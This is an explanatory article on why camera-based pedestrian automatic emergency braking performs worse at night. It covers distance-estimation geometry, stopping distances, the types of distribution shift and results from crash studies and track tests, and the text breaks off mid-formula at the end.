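# Day-to-night distribution shift in learned perception for automatic emergency braking

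## What does an automatic braking system work out from an image?

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes a car when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted enough. Pedestrian AEB does this for people on foot. Most such systems rely on a camera behind the windscreen and a perception model, the learned component that identifies objects and estimates their positions and distances from camera images, sometimes with radar data. Engineers train the model on labelled examples. If those examples show mostly daylight and the car then drives at night, the camera images no longer resemble the training images. This mismatch is called a distribution shift. The day-to-night case matters because 77 percent of pedestrian deaths in the United States happen in the dark, according to *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, the 2024 AEB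 rule from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the country's car safety regulator.

Under that rule, AEB warns the driver of a coming collision, applies the brakes if the driver does not respond, and adds braking force if the driver brakes too weakly. To do any of this, the system must determine whether something is in the car's path, how far away it is, and how fast the gap is closing. A camera image contains none of this information directly, and most of the engineering work is estimating it from the image.

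### From exposure to brake pressure

The camera's sensor first collects light during an exposure lasting a fraction of a second, then converts it into a grid of brightness values. NHTSA noted in its 2023 proposal for the rule that the camera depends on reflected light, much as a human eye does. The headlamps, the exposure setting and the sensor's sensitivity therefore all affect the image the software receives.

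An object detector, now usually a neural network, then draws a box around each object it detects in the image and gives the box a class (such as car, pedestrian or cyclist) and a confidence score. The software drops boxes that score below a threshold. If it drops a pedestrian's box, no later step takes that pedestrian into account.

Next comes distance, which a single photograph does not record. One classic solution appears in a patent application from Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance cameras. Stein, Ferencz and Avni (2007), in *Estimating distance to an object using a sequence of images*, start from the point where the obstacle meets the road. On a flat road, the nearer that point is, the further below the horizon it appears in the image:

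Z = f × H / y

Here Z is the distance, f the focal length of the lens in pixels, H the height of the camera above the road, and y the number of pixels between the horizon and the obstacle's bottom edge. If f is 1,000 pixels and H is 1.2 m, a car whose tyres touch the road 60 pixels below the horizon is 20 m away, and one at 30 pixels is 40 m away. If the system places the bottom edge one pixel too close to the horizon, its estimate is wrong by about 0.3 m at 20 m and about 1.4 m at 40 m. Doubling the distance quadruples the error, and better calibration does not prevent this. The survey *Vision-based Vehicle Speed Estimation* (2021) gives the same quadratic growth for perfectly calibrated cameras, whether the system has one lens or two.

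It is therefore worth extra effort to locate the bottom edge accurately. By day, the patent's procedure searches for the dark patch of shadow under the car ahead. At night it uses a separate, hand-written rule and searches for a bright strip of road lit by that car's own headlamps. The procedure also reduces the error by relying on the car's width staying constant. It estimates the true width over many frames with a Kalman filter, which weighs each new measurement against a running estimate, and then calculates the distance from how wide the car appears in the latest frame. For a pedestrian, who may turn sideways, it uses height instead.

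Closing speed calculated by subtracting one distance estimate from the next is noisy, because the difference between two noisy numbers is noisier than either. Dagan, Mano and colleagues, in *Forward collision warning with a single camera*, avoided the subtraction by calculating the time to collision directly from the size and position of the vehicle in the image. If the speeds stay constant and the image of the car ahead grows by a factor S during an interval Δt, the time left is Δt / (S − 1). For example, growth of 5 percent in a tenth of a second means a collision in two seconds. The calculation doesn't require the car's distance or true width.

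Tracking links detections of the same object across successive frames into a record of that object. It also filters out false detections, because a reflection that looks like an obstacle in one frame has usually gone by the next. Akula, Kandhasamy and Ganesan (2026), in *Radar-Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking*, built a complete system on a golf cart and let it act only on objects that had appeared in three consecutive radar updates. This requirement delays braking: at twenty updates a second, the third update arrives a tenth of a second after the first, and a car at 60 km/h travels 1.7 m in that time.

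The software uses the tracks to decide whether to brake. *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a design in which each object has a range, a lateral position and a time to collision. From these, the controller calculates how strong a response each object requires, then chooses the strongest: keep going, decelerate or brake hard. Perception errors therefore differ greatly in importance. Missing a pedestrian on the far pavement doesn't change the action, but if the pedestrian is in the strip of road the car needs for stopping, the car can drive on when it should brake hard.

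Other controllers compare the time the car needs to brake with the time to collision. The algorithm in *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions* (2019) divides the first by the second and starts an emergency stop when the ratio passes 0.99 and the probability of a collision exceeds one half. A ratio of 0.99 leaves almost no time to spare. Systems can also respond in steps, as in *Implementing an Autonomous Emergency Braking with Simulink using two Radar Sensors* (2019), which describes a warning, then partial braking in stages, then full braking.

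Automatic braking systems wait before braking to avoid false activation, which is braking when no collision is imminent. False activation can startle the driver and lead to a crash from behind. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026), a technical report from a simulated driving challenge, shows the trade-off between braking early and avoiding false activation. An early setting started to brake at least one second before impact in 38 of 41 recorded front collisions, but it also braked in 29 of 46 runs that had no incident. The developers obtained these counts by replaying recorded images, so the braking could not change what happened next.

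Finally, the car has to apply the brakes without the driver pressing the pedal. AEB does this with hardware from electronic stability control, which can already brake individual wheels, and from the antilock system, which reduces brake pressure when a wheel is about to lock.

### How much road the car needs

Everything up to the braking decision concerns the obstacle distance, the gap between the car and the thing ahead. The controller has to compare it with a different length, the required braking distance: the road the car needs to stop. For a stationary obstacle,

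required braking distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

The first term is the road that passes under the car between recognition and the moment the brakes bite. The second is the road it covers while slowing down. With a delay of 0.3 s and a deceleration of 8 m/s², firm braking on dry asphalt, the figures are these:

| Speed | Covered during the delay | Covered while braking | Required braking distance | Lost per further 0.5 s before recognition |
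|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 3.3 m | 7.7 m | 11 m | 5.6 m |
| 60 km/h | 5.0 m | 17.4 m | 22 m | 8.3 m |
| 100 km/h | 8.3 m | 48.2 m | 57 m | 13.9 m |

The key distance for perception is the detection distance, which is how far away an obstacle is when the system first recognises it reliably enough to act. If the detection distance is at least as long as the required braking distance, the car stops in time. If it is shorter, the car hits the obstacle, and the impact speed rises steeply with the shortfall. For example, if a car travelling at 60 km/h could just have stopped in time but recognises the obstacle half a second late, it loses 8.3 m of braking distance. It then has only 9 m left to brake and hits the obstacle at about 42 km/h.

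When the car ahead is moving at a steady speed, the distance needed depends on the closing speed instead of the following car's own speed. A car going 60 km/h behind one going 20 km/h closes at 40 km/h, so it needs the 11 m in the first row.

Both constants are debatable. A delay of 0.3 s is somewhat short. The simulation in *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions* assumes 0.2 s each for tracking and for the brakes, and *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) cites 170 ms to sense that braking is necessary and 200 ms to brake. An extra tenth of a second adds 1.7 m to the stopping distance at 60 km/h. The deceleration matters far more. In crash-imminent braking tests of cars from model years 2017 to 2019, NHTSA observed decelerations from 0.31 to 1.27 g, where 1 g is 9.8 m/s². For a car traveling at 60 km/h, the formula gives stopping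 distances of 51 m and 16 m at those extremes.

Some papers don't distinguish the required braking distance from the distance to the obstacle. *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder* (Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos, 2021) describes its network in one passage as predicting the "braking distance" for a camera image, and in another as estimating the distance to the nearest obstacle in front. Its experiments measure the distance to the obstacle. The two are easy to confuse because both are lengths of road in front of the car, but they depend on different things. If the road is slippery and the brakes manage only 4 m/s², the required braking distance at 60 km/h grows from 22 m to 40 m, while the distance to the obstacle stays the same.

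### One network in place of several steps

Cai and colleagues also illustrate the main alternative to the modular chain. Their perception network estimates the distance to an obstacle directly from the image, without first producing boxes, classes or measured widths. A second network, trained separately, uses that distance and the car's own speed to set the braking force. In a driving simulator, after training on 15,920 images with obstacles spread almost evenly between 0 and 50 m, the perception network had an average error of 0.06 m on new images of the same kind.

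That is better than the geometry of a single lens would suggest, and the simulator's tidy scenes surely help. The drawback is that nobody specified which features of the image the network should use. In *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) investigated one network of this family, MonoDepth. It ignored the apparent size of familiar obstacles and relied on their vertical position in the image. It had learned something like the formula that uses the horizon, with the same weaknesses. It corrected only partly for the camera pitching up or down, and it needed a strong edge where the obstacle touches the ground.

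The two designs also fail differently. A detector can return nothing, and the car then drives on as if the road were clear. A network that estimates distance directly always returns a number, right or wrong, and an engineer investigating a failure has no missing box or misplaced edge to find. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* describes a hybrid, which added a separate obstacle detector and braking rule to a network that drove the whole car from camera images, because the network's most serious mistake was running into slower cars ahead.

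Radar measures distance, which a single camera does poorly because it lacks depth perception. A radar unit sends out a radio wave and times the echo to get the distance, and it compares the outgoing and returning signals to get the relative speed. According to NHTSA, automotive radar can reach more than 200 m and is relatively unaffected by the time of day. But radar is poor at identifying objects, and people reflect radio waves weakly, so the two sensors are used for different tasks. In an early production system from Volvo Cars, the radar detected objects and measured their distance, and the camera determined what they were. Systems usually rely more on the camera for pedestrians, so image quality is especially important for detecting them.

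Akula and colleagues took this division to an extreme. In their golf cart, the radar supplies position and speed, and the camera only checks whether the indicated patch of image contains enough edges to be a solid object. The cart braked in all 33 staged emergencies, but also in all three sessions in which the obstacle stood beside its path. Both results follow from its braking rule. At 30 km/h, the cart may brake as soon as a confirmed obstacle comes within 25 m, whereas the stopping formula gives a distance of 7 m, or 11 m if the brakes are only half as strong. A system with that much margin will seldom brake too late, so the perfect score is little evidence of how well it detects obstacles.

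### When use differs from training

For a perception model, let x be the image and y the correct answer, here the obstacle distance. Training draws pairs of the two from a joint distribution p(x, y), which states how often each combination of image and distance occurs. Driving draws them from another, q(x, y). Distribution shift is any difference between p and q. To sort the differences, Damke and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs*, write the joint distribution in two ways:

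q(x, y) = q(y | x) q(x) = q(x | y) q(y)

The vertical bar means "given", so q(y | x) is the distribution of correct answers for a given image. Each kind of shift changes one factor and holds another fixed.

In **covariate shift**, q(x) ≠ p(x) while q(y | x) = p(y | x). The images change, but the correct answer for a given image stays the same. Cai and colleagues, for example, trained their network with the simulator's rain setting between 0 and 20 and tested it between 30 and 100. The obstacles were as far away as before, but the network's distance error could exceed 15 m, two thirds of the distance a car needs to stop from 60 km/h.

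**Target shift** occurs when q(y) ≠ p(y) but q(x | y) = p(x | y). Some distances become more or less frequent, but obstacles at any given distance look the same as before. This happens when a model trained on motorways, where gaps are long, is used in a city traffic jam. The shift causes errors on ambiguous images. By Bayes' rule, the best estimate for an image depends on how common each distance is, so the model's estimate for a blurred shape that might be 15 m or 40 m away is biased towards the distances that were common in training. Cai and colleagues tested a drastic version by removing every example between 15 and 45 m from the training set, and the network made large errors.

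In **concept shift**, the correct answer for the same image changes, so q(y | x) ≠ p(y | x). In the pure case, the distribution of images stays the same, with q(x) = p(x). Suppose a model is trained on a van whose camera is 1.5 m above the road. By the horizon formula, an obstacle touching the ground 30 pixels below the horizon is 50 m away. If the same camera and model are then fitted to a low car, with the camera at 1.2 m, the same 30 pixels correspond to 40 m. The model still outputs 50 m, so the car brakes late.

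Cai and colleagues used another example, a vehicle ahead that is twice the normal size, for which their network at first estimated a distance much shorter than the true one. They class this as "label concept shift", a variant that holds the distribution of distances fixed instead of the distribution of images. The term fits only loosely, because the images differ. A double-sized car at 40 m looks as wide as an ordinary car at 20 m, but its tyres meet the road closer to the horizon. A model that estimates distance from width alone would still give both cars the same distance.

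The choice of y also determines whether worn tyres cause a shift. They don't change how far away an obstacle is, so there is no shift if y is the obstacle distance. But they do increase the required braking distance, so if that is y, the same image now has a larger correct value. This is concept shift, and no improvement to the camera would make it detectable.

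## How much worse do production cars brake for pedestrians in the dark?

A system whose perception model was trained mostly on daylight images should prevent fewer crashes after dark, because night changes almost every image the camera takes. American crash records only partly support this. In *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk*, Cicchino (2022) found that cars with pedestrian AEB had 25 to 27 percent fewer pedestrian crashes than cars without it, but found no evidence of a benefit in the dark on roads without street lighting. On lit roads, the systems did about as well at night as by day.

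### Crash records

Cicchino, a researcher at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in the United States, studied only car models on which pedestrian AEB was optional, so every car with the system had close counterparts without it. She made the comparison in two ways.

The first counts crashes per insured vehicle year, meaning one car insured for one year. It uses Poisson regression, a standard model for counts of rare events:

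log(expected crashes / insured vehicle years) = a + b × AEB + other factors

Here AEB is 1 for a car with the system and 0 for a car without it. The other factors include the driver's age and gender and the quality of the headlamps. If b is −0.31, cars with the system have e^−0.31 = 0.73 times the crash rate of cars without it, or 27 percent fewer crashes.

An insured year, however, may include 5,000 km of driving or 50,000. The second method, quasi-induced exposure, accounts for this by using a type of crash that the system cannot influence to estimate how much the cars are driven. Being hit from behind would be a plausible choice. If cars without pedestrian AEB had 100 pedestrian crashes for every 1,000 crashes of that type, and cars with it had 73, the reduction would again be 27 percent. Extra driving would raise both counts alike, so it would not affect the ratio. The two methods' estimates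 were within two percentage points of each other, and for crashes with injuries they were 29 and 30 percent. Because the methods rest on different assumptions, this agreement makes the overall benefit fairly secure.

The result for unlit roads is based on much less data. According to IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022), the study covered nearly 1,500 police-reported crashes of cars from model years 2017 to 2020, but only about 650 had detailed information on lighting, speed limit and how the crash happened. Among those, pedestrian AEB lowered the odds of a pedestrian crash by 32 percent in daylight and by 33 percent under artificial light at dawn, dusk or night. In unlit areas at night, the odds were the same with and without it.

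With so few crashes, the study could have missed a real benefit. Suppose 100 of the 650 crashes happened on unlit roads, split evenly between cars with and without the system (these numbers are invented). The standard error of the log ratio is then about √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2, and the 95 percent interval for the ratio runs from roughly 0.68 to 1.48, which just includes a true reduction of 30 percent (a ratio of 0.70). Cicchino concluded that there was no evidence that the system was effective in such conditions, which is a weaker claim than that it was ineffective.

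Cicchino also found no reduction in pedestrian crashes on roads with limits of 50 mph (80 km/h) or more, compared with reductions of 32 percent at limits up to 25 mph and 34 percent at 30 to 35 mph. Unlit roads are often fast country roads, so this result and the one for unlit roads may partly reflect the same crashes. With the delay and deceleration assumed earlier, a car needs about 38 m to stop from 80 km/h, against 11 m from 40 km/h. If the system recognises a pedestrian at 25 m, a car travelling at 80 km/h would therefore hit the pedestrian even in daylight.

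Cicchino's result for unlit roads also comes from cars from 2017 to 2020, the newest of which are now about six years old, so it can't safely be applied unchanged to cars now on sale. David Aylor, who manages active safety testing at IIHS, pointed out in 2022 that the systems with the best results in the institute's night tests were too new to appear in the crash data. Track tests give some idea of how much newer cars have improved. They also address the problem of speed, since the tester can hold it constant and change only the light.

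### The same crossing by day and by night

The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring club, tested cars of the same generation as those in Cicchino's data. For *Automatic Emergency Braking with Pedestrian Detection* (2019), AAA drove four cars from model year 2019 (a Chevrolet Malibu, a Honda Accord, a Tesla Model 3 and a Toyota Camry) toward an adult dummy crossing the road. The night runs were at 25 mph (40 km/h). AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) lists these night runs individually. Each car made four, and all sixteen ended in a collision at full speed without a warning.

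The same cars also performed poorly by day. At 20 mph they avoided the adult in 40 percent of runs, and at 30 mph only one of the four cars avoided the adult, in two runs out of five. AAA ran the 25 mph test only at night, so its 2019 runs don't give an exact day-to-night difference. The daytime result at 25 mph would probably fall between the results at 20 and 30 mph, which is still better than zero in sixteen runs at night.

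IIHS ran a more direct comparison while it was developing a night-time rating. It repeated its daytime pedestrian test in full darkness on eight small SUVs from eight manufacturers, using both high beams and low beams. Performance generally fell from "superior", the top daytime grade, to "advanced" on high beams and "basic" on low beams. The exception was a Volkswagen Taos, whose system used only radar. It did as well in the dark as in daylight, but its daytime performance was the worst of the eight.

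By 2025 the four models AAA had tested had improved a great deal. The club bought or borrowed current versions (a 2024 Accord and 2025 models of the others) and repeated the night test, in which each car drove at 40 km/h on dry, flat asphalt with low beams and no street lighting while an adult dummy walked across at 5 km/h. This time it also ran the same test in daylight, and ran both again with the dummy in a high-visibility shirt and trousers like those road workers wear. Each car made five runs per condition. The distances below are averages over the runs in which the car gave a warning.

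| Car | Warning distance, day | Warning distance, night | Collisions avoided, day | Collisions avoided, night | Night, high-visibility clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 18.0 m | 9.5 m (3 runs) | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry | 22.0 m | 22.3 m | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 18.5 m | 10.8 m (4 runs) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 25.2 m | 25.5 m | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

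With the dummy in ordinary clothing, the cars avoided it in 18 of 20 runs by day and 12 of 20 at night. The Accord and the Malibu account for the whole drop, and the Camry behaved almost identically in both conditions.

The warning distance is the closest these tests come to measuring the detection distance, since a car must recognise the dummy before it can warn about it. For the Accord it fell by 8.5 m, or about three quarters of a second at 40 km/h, excluding the two runs in which the car never reacted. As the stopping formula predicts, the Accord stopped with a little over a metre to spare in the two runs where it warned at 10.6 m and 10.9 m, but hit the dummy at 17.5 km/h in the run where it warned at 6.9 m.

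A car that failed to avoid one pedestrian in four would still pass five runs in a row about a quarter of the time (0.75⁵ = 0.24), so the Camry's clean record is good evidence that it can avoid pedestrians but poor evidence that it does so reliably. AAA's main finding, a rise from 0 percent of collisions avoided in 2019 to 60 percent in 2025, is too large for chance to explain. The cars also became much better by day over the same years, so part of the rise comes from improvements that would help at any hour, such as harder or earlier braking, rather than from better detection in the dark.

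The Camry also shows that the problem of darkness can be solved at 40 km/h. Its low beams evidently lit a dummy in ordinary clothes well enough for the system to recognise it from more than 21 m away, about twice the car's stopping distance at that speed. AAA did not test the speeds at which Cicchino found no benefit, and a warning at 22 m would come much too late at 80 km/h.

### When brighter clothing makes things worse

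In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested for IIHS whether making a pedestrian brighter always helps, as it should if lack of light is the only problem. They used three SUVs from model year 2023, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. Each car approached a crosswalk at 40 km/h while an adult dummy crossed from the near or the far side. Light towers set the average light level at the crosswalk to 0, 10 or 20 lux. US federal guidance recommends 20 lux for crosswalks.

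The dummy wore one of four outfits: black clothes, white clothes, black with a reflective running jacket, or black with retroreflective strips around the limbs and joints. Retroreflective material returns headlamp light towards the car, and strips at the joints help human drivers by making the walking motion recognisable. Kidd and Spivey measured the percentage of its speed that the car lost between the start of automatic braking and the impact, with 100 percent meaning no collision.

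| Dummy and lighting | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, low beams, no road lighting | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Black, high beams, no road lighting | 40% | 68% | 100% |
| Black, low beams, 20 lux | some reduction | 84% | 100% |
| Reflective jacket, low beams, no road lighting | 0% | 53% | 100% |
| Reflective jacket, low beams, 20 lux | 0% | 62% | 100% |
| Strips at the joints, low beams, any road lighting | 0% | 0% | 100% in all trials but one |

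More light on a dummy in black clothes helped both of the weaker cars, though the Mazda needed 20 lux and reduced its speed by only 31 percent at 10 lux. The strips had the opposite effect. With 20 lux on the crosswalk, the Mazda lost most of its speed before reaching a dummy in plain black, but it did not brake at all when the dummy had strips on its arms and legs. Under street lighting, the Honda responded to a dummy in either black or white clothing, but it never responded to the jacket or the strips.

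Over all 167 trials, the Honda hit the dummy in 84 percent, the Mazda in 88 percent and the Subaru in 2 percent. These shares aren't crash rates for ordinary nights, because Kidd and Spivey chose the mixture of clothing and lighting and ended a series early once a car had clearly failed or succeeded. Comparisons within one car are more informative. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the two systems may have perceived the strips as separate fragments and so missed the human form, but they did not test this. In IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the institute's president, David Harkey, concluded that some carmakers need to adjust their systems.

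AAA's results with high-visibility clothing fit this for only one car. The Accord, another Honda, reacted to the dummy in three of five night runs with ordinary clothing and in none of five with the bright outfit. With only five runs per outfit, the difference could be luck, but the CR-V had failed in the same way at a different laboratory. The Malibu avoided the bright dummy more often than the plain one, and the Camry and the Tesla coped with both. The strips in Kidd and Spivey's test were on black cloth, while AAA's outfit had its reflective material on fluorescent fabric, which may have left more of the body visible between the bands.

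The most recent test comes from the German motoring club ADAC (2026). *ADAC-Studie* (Hesse, 2026) reports that the club tested a Mercedes CLA, a Tesla Model Y, a BYD Seal, a Hyundai Tucson, a Dacia Duster and an Opel Astra in the dark. All six recognised an adult in an ordinary high-visibility vest in time and avoided a collision. When the adult wore standardised reflective workwear, nearly all of them reacted too late or not at all.

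Clothing made the most difference with the child dummy. Every car detected it in dark clothing, but almost every car missed it in reflective clothing with a school bag. Only the Mercedes recognised a child in reflective clothing who ran out from behind a parked car.

This is strong evidence against the idea that darkness alone is the problem. Both versions of the test were in the dark, and dark cloth returns far less of the headlamps' light than retroreflective material does. If the cars had simply lacked light, they should have had more trouble with the child in dark clothes. Instead, they handled that child and failed with the one in retroreflective material, so the failure depended on what the child looked like.

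AAA's daytime runs show that the failure requires darkness as well as high-visibility clothing. In daylight the Accord avoided the dummy wearing that clothing in all five runs, but at night the car never braked for it. Reflective bands look ordinary in daylight but very bright when headlamps are the main source of light.

Covariate shift would produce this pattern if people in reflective gear at night were rare in the training images, but there are other possible explanations. Glare from the material might overwhelm the camera's sensor before any learned component processes the image. ADAC also changed two things at once, and a school bag alters a child's outline even if it isn't reflective.

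### Which part of the car failed?

A track test records when a car warned, when it braked and how fast it was going on impact. The sensor, headlamps, perception model and braking rule all contribute to the result, but the tester can't observe their separate effects. Several of the runs described above show that blaming perception for a collision can be misleading.

In AAA's daytime runs, the Tesla warned of the dummy in ordinary clothing from about 25 m away every time, so it had detected something in its path in good time, but it never braked automatically. The driver followed the protocol and lifted off the accelerator at the warning, and regenerative braking, in which the motor slows the car while recharging the battery, then slowed the car at no more than 0.2 g. The car missed the dummy by 14 to 22 cm three times, presumably because the dummy had just had time to walk clear, and hit it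 at about 26 km/h twice. At night the car did brake automatically, though very late, and avoided four collisions out of five. Its lower collision count at night is more likely due to its braking rule reacting differently to similar detections than to better detection in the dark.

Two of the Malibu's night runs are even more puzzling. In one, the car began to brake 8.88 m from the dummy and stopped 1.23 m short of it. In the other, it began to brake at 8.81 m but averaged only about 0.2 g and hit the dummy at 35 km/h. The software may have stopped detecting the dummy after first finding it, or the controller may have limited the braking because its confidence was low, but the two would look the same from outside the car.

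The effect of headlamps is also hard to isolate. Kidd and Spivey's high-beam trials leave little doubt that light from the car matters, but SUVs with better headlamps did not reliably brake better in IIHS's test of eight models. The two worst performers on low beams, a Honda CR-V and a Volvo XC40, both had headlamps that IIHS rates as good. A Toyota C-HR performed best, even when IIHS tested it with headlamps rated poor.

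The type of sensor did not explain the results either. The two best cars at night, the C-HR and a Ford Bronco Sport, both combined camera and radar, but so did three cars that did no better than the two with cameras alone. One of the camera-only cars was a 2019 Subaru Forester, whose successor avoided nearly every collision in Kidd and Spivey's trials. Something else must explain these differences, and software is an obvious candidate.

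According to Hesse, ADAC also thinks the cause lies less in the sensors than in the software that classifies road users, and that updates could fix many of the problems. The Mercedes gives this some support because it shows that a production car can recognise a child in reflective clothing at night. But ADAC observed braking, not classifications, and the Mercedes may have better sensors as well as better software. Kidd and Spivey left the same question open for their own results, writing that either the hardware is insufficient or the detection algorithms are too brittle.

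ADAC's results can't be used to rank the cars either. The club based its trials on the night tests of Euro NCAP, the European safety rating programme, but determined a separate reference speed for each car. A car that fails at a hypothetical 50 km/h may still have a better system than one that passes at 30 km/h. The design is well suited to comparing how the same car responds to two outfits, and the finding about reflective clothing is based on that comparison.

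Testing organisations around the world use mannequins built to common specifications, and Kidd and Spivey warn that this may encourage manufacturers to design for the mannequin. A system could then brake well for the standard mannequin in its standard clothes but much less well for the variety of people on real roads. Some of the improvement between 2019 and 2025 may come from designing for the mannequin, although AAA's tests with high-visibility clothing suggest that the improvement in the Camry and the Tesla is not limited to one outfit.

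What the manufacturers trained on is the most important missing fact for judging whether distribution shift caused these failures. A tester who buys an Accord does not find out how many night images its perception model was trained on, or how many of those showed people in reflective trousers. If Honda used plenty of both, there may have been little or no shift, and the failures point to the camera, the lamps or the difficulty of the task. If it used few, the shift alone could explain the failures. Distinguishing between these explanations requires experiments on models whose training images the experimenter has chosen.

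## Why does a model trained on daylight images fail at night?

A model trained on daylight images does worse at night because night images contain less information and look different from the images it learned from. Researchers can measure these two effects separately by comparing the model with one trained on labelled night images. Pavlitska, Stüven and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Specialized Object Detection via Model-Level Mixtures of Experts*, trained eight pairs of detectors that allow this comparison. The detectors' scores imply that the mismatch between training and use caused between 26 and 71 percent of the night-time loss, depending on the detector, and that the difficulty of night caused the rest.

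### What the camera loses in the dark

Light reaches the sensor as individual photons, which arrive at random moments. If a pixel collects N photons on average during an exposure, the count varies from one exposure to the next with a standard deviation of √N. This variation is photon noise, and it gives a signal-to-noise ratio of

N / √N = √N

A pixel that collects 10,000 photons by day has a signal-to-noise ratio of 100, so photon noise changes its brightness by about 1 percent. With one ten-thousandth of the light, it collects one photon on average, and the noise is as large as the signal. Differences this large are realistic. Direct sunlight gives about 100,000 lux, 5,000 times the 20 lux that US guidance recommends for crosswalks, and an unlit road is even darker. Raising the sensor's sensitivity doesn't help much, because it amplifies the photon noise along with the signal.

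A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *DarkDriving* when they photographed the same scenes by day and by night. Their automated car repeated its routes around a closed test field so precisely that the paired images match to within centimetres. At night they cut the camera's rate from ten images a second to six to allow longer exposures, and kept the car to about 9 mph (14 km/h), partly to avoid blur.

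A braking system has to work at normal speeds, and at 60 km/h a car moves 0.56 m during an exposure of a thirtieth of a second. With the camera assumed earlier (a focal length of 1,000 pixels, 1.2 m above the road), this movement blurs the edge where the feet of a pedestrian 20 m away touch the road by 1.7 pixels. At that distance, each pixel of error in the edge's position changes the distance estimate by about 0.3 m.

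On an unlit road, nearly all the light comes from the car's own headlamps. At twice the distance, a pedestrian receives a quarter of the headlamp light and covers a quarter as many pixels, so the camera collects a sixteenth as much light from them. In daylight it would collect a quarter as much. Low beams make this worse because they point downwards and have a sharp upper cut-off to avoid dazzling oncoming drivers. Near the limit of their reach, they may light a pedestrian's shoes and trousers but leave the head and chest almost black.

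Bright lights also cause problems. An exposure long enough to show dark clothing can drive the pixels showing headlamps and street lamps to their maximum value. The lens also scatters some of the lamps' light across neighbouring parts of the image. *DepthDark* (2025) simulates this flare separately from sensor noise when it turns ordinary images into artificial night scenes.

Retroreflective strips can saturate the sensor while the cloth between them stays dark. The image then shows a few bright bars without a human outline. This may be why nearly all the cars in ADAC's trials failed when tested with reflective workwear, but nobody has published the images those cars recorded.

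### How the network responds to a darker image

Lengyel, Garg and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on this question in *Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation with a Physics Prior* (2021). They assembled the Common Objects Day and Night (CODaN) dataset, which has ten classes, including bicycles and motorcycles. They trained ResNet-18, a small image classifier, on 1,000 daytime photographs per class and tested it on 300 day and 300 night photographs per class. It classified 80.4 percent of the day images correctly, but only 48.3 percent of the night images.

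We can learn little from those scores about how well a current detector would do. CODaN also has no reference model trained on night images, so we can't tell how much of the 32-point loss came from the shift. But Lengyel and colleagues tested variations of the network, and the results help explain what goes wrong inside it.

The researchers first used computer-generated objects to isolate the effect of lighting. The network learned ten classes under one standard light and was then tested on objects from the same classes under lights of other intensities and colours. Its accuracy fell quickly as the light became less like the standard. The researchers also found that darker images shifted the average activations (the numbers that one layer passes to the next) in every layer they examined.

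This happens because the first layers of such a network respond mainly to edges, which are differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels. When the light dims, the differences shrink. Many networks then apply batch normalisation, which rescales each activation a:

(a − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the activation's mean and standard deviation, which the network normally keeps from training. Suppose that in daylight μ is 10 and σ is 4. An edge with an activation of 14 then becomes +1. If the same edge gives only 7 at night, it becomes −0.75. The next step in many networks sets negative values to zero, so the edge disappears from the calculation. (Real networks also apply a learned scale and offset, which this example leaves out.)

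Two variations support this account. Accuracy at night rose to 55.6 percent when Lengyel and colleagues recalculated μ and σ from the test images, and to 59.7 percent when they divided the strength of each edge by the local brightness, so that dimmer light no longer weakened it. Neither network had trained on night images. The second variation recovered about a third of the accuracy lost at night, which suggests that at least that much of the loss came from a needless dependence on brightness.

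Colour mattered less. A network that received only brightness scored 51.4 percent at night and did as well by day as the original. A filter that discarded shadow edges as well as overall brightness reached 53.4 percent at night, better than the original network but worse than the filter that discarded overall brightness alone. Because it also discarded other brightness edges, the result doesn't show how much shadows contribute. On the road, though, the dark patch under a car is a useful daytime cue that headlamps can erase. Stein and colleagues wrote a separate rule for night, but a network trained only on daylight images has had no chance to learn one.

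*Interpretable Distribution Shift Detection using Optimal Transport* (Hulkund, Fusi and colleagues, 2022) illustrates how brightness can mislead. It pairs images from two collections so that the total difference between paired images is as small as possible. In the CODaN dataset, night-time bicycles matched daytime motorcycles more closely than daytime bicycles, apparently because bicycles look darker at night. This was a preliminary comparison of images, so it doesn't prove that a detector would make the same mistake.

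### From lower confidence to a later brake command

Weak or unfamiliar edges often lower a detector's confidence score. Even a small drop can make the detector miss an object if it takes the score below the detection threshold.

Consider a car approaching a pedestrian at 60 km/h. Its camera takes 20 images a second, the confidence threshold is 0.5, and the tracker requires three detections in a row. By day the pedestrian's score passes 0.5 at 40 m, and the car stops easily. At night the scores might develop like this (the numbers are invented):

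| Distance to pedestrian | Confidence at night | Detections in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 26.0 m | 0.52 | 1 |
| 25.2 m | 0.47 | 0 |
| 24.3 m | 0.55 | 1 |
| 23.5 m | 0.49 | 0 |
| 22.7 m | 0.56 | 1 |
| 21.8 m | 0.58 | 2 |
| 21.0 m | 0.61 | 3 |

The tracker confirms the pedestrian at 21.0 m, but the car needs 22.4 m to stop, so it hits the pedestrian at about 17 km/h. If the two weak frames had scored 0.03 higher, the tracker would have confirmed the pedestrian at 24.3 m and the car would have stopped with almost 2 m to spare.

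The average delay follows from the probability p that the detector finds the pedestrian in any one frame. If frames succeed or fail independently, the expected number of frames until three successive detections is

1/p + 1/p² + 1/p³

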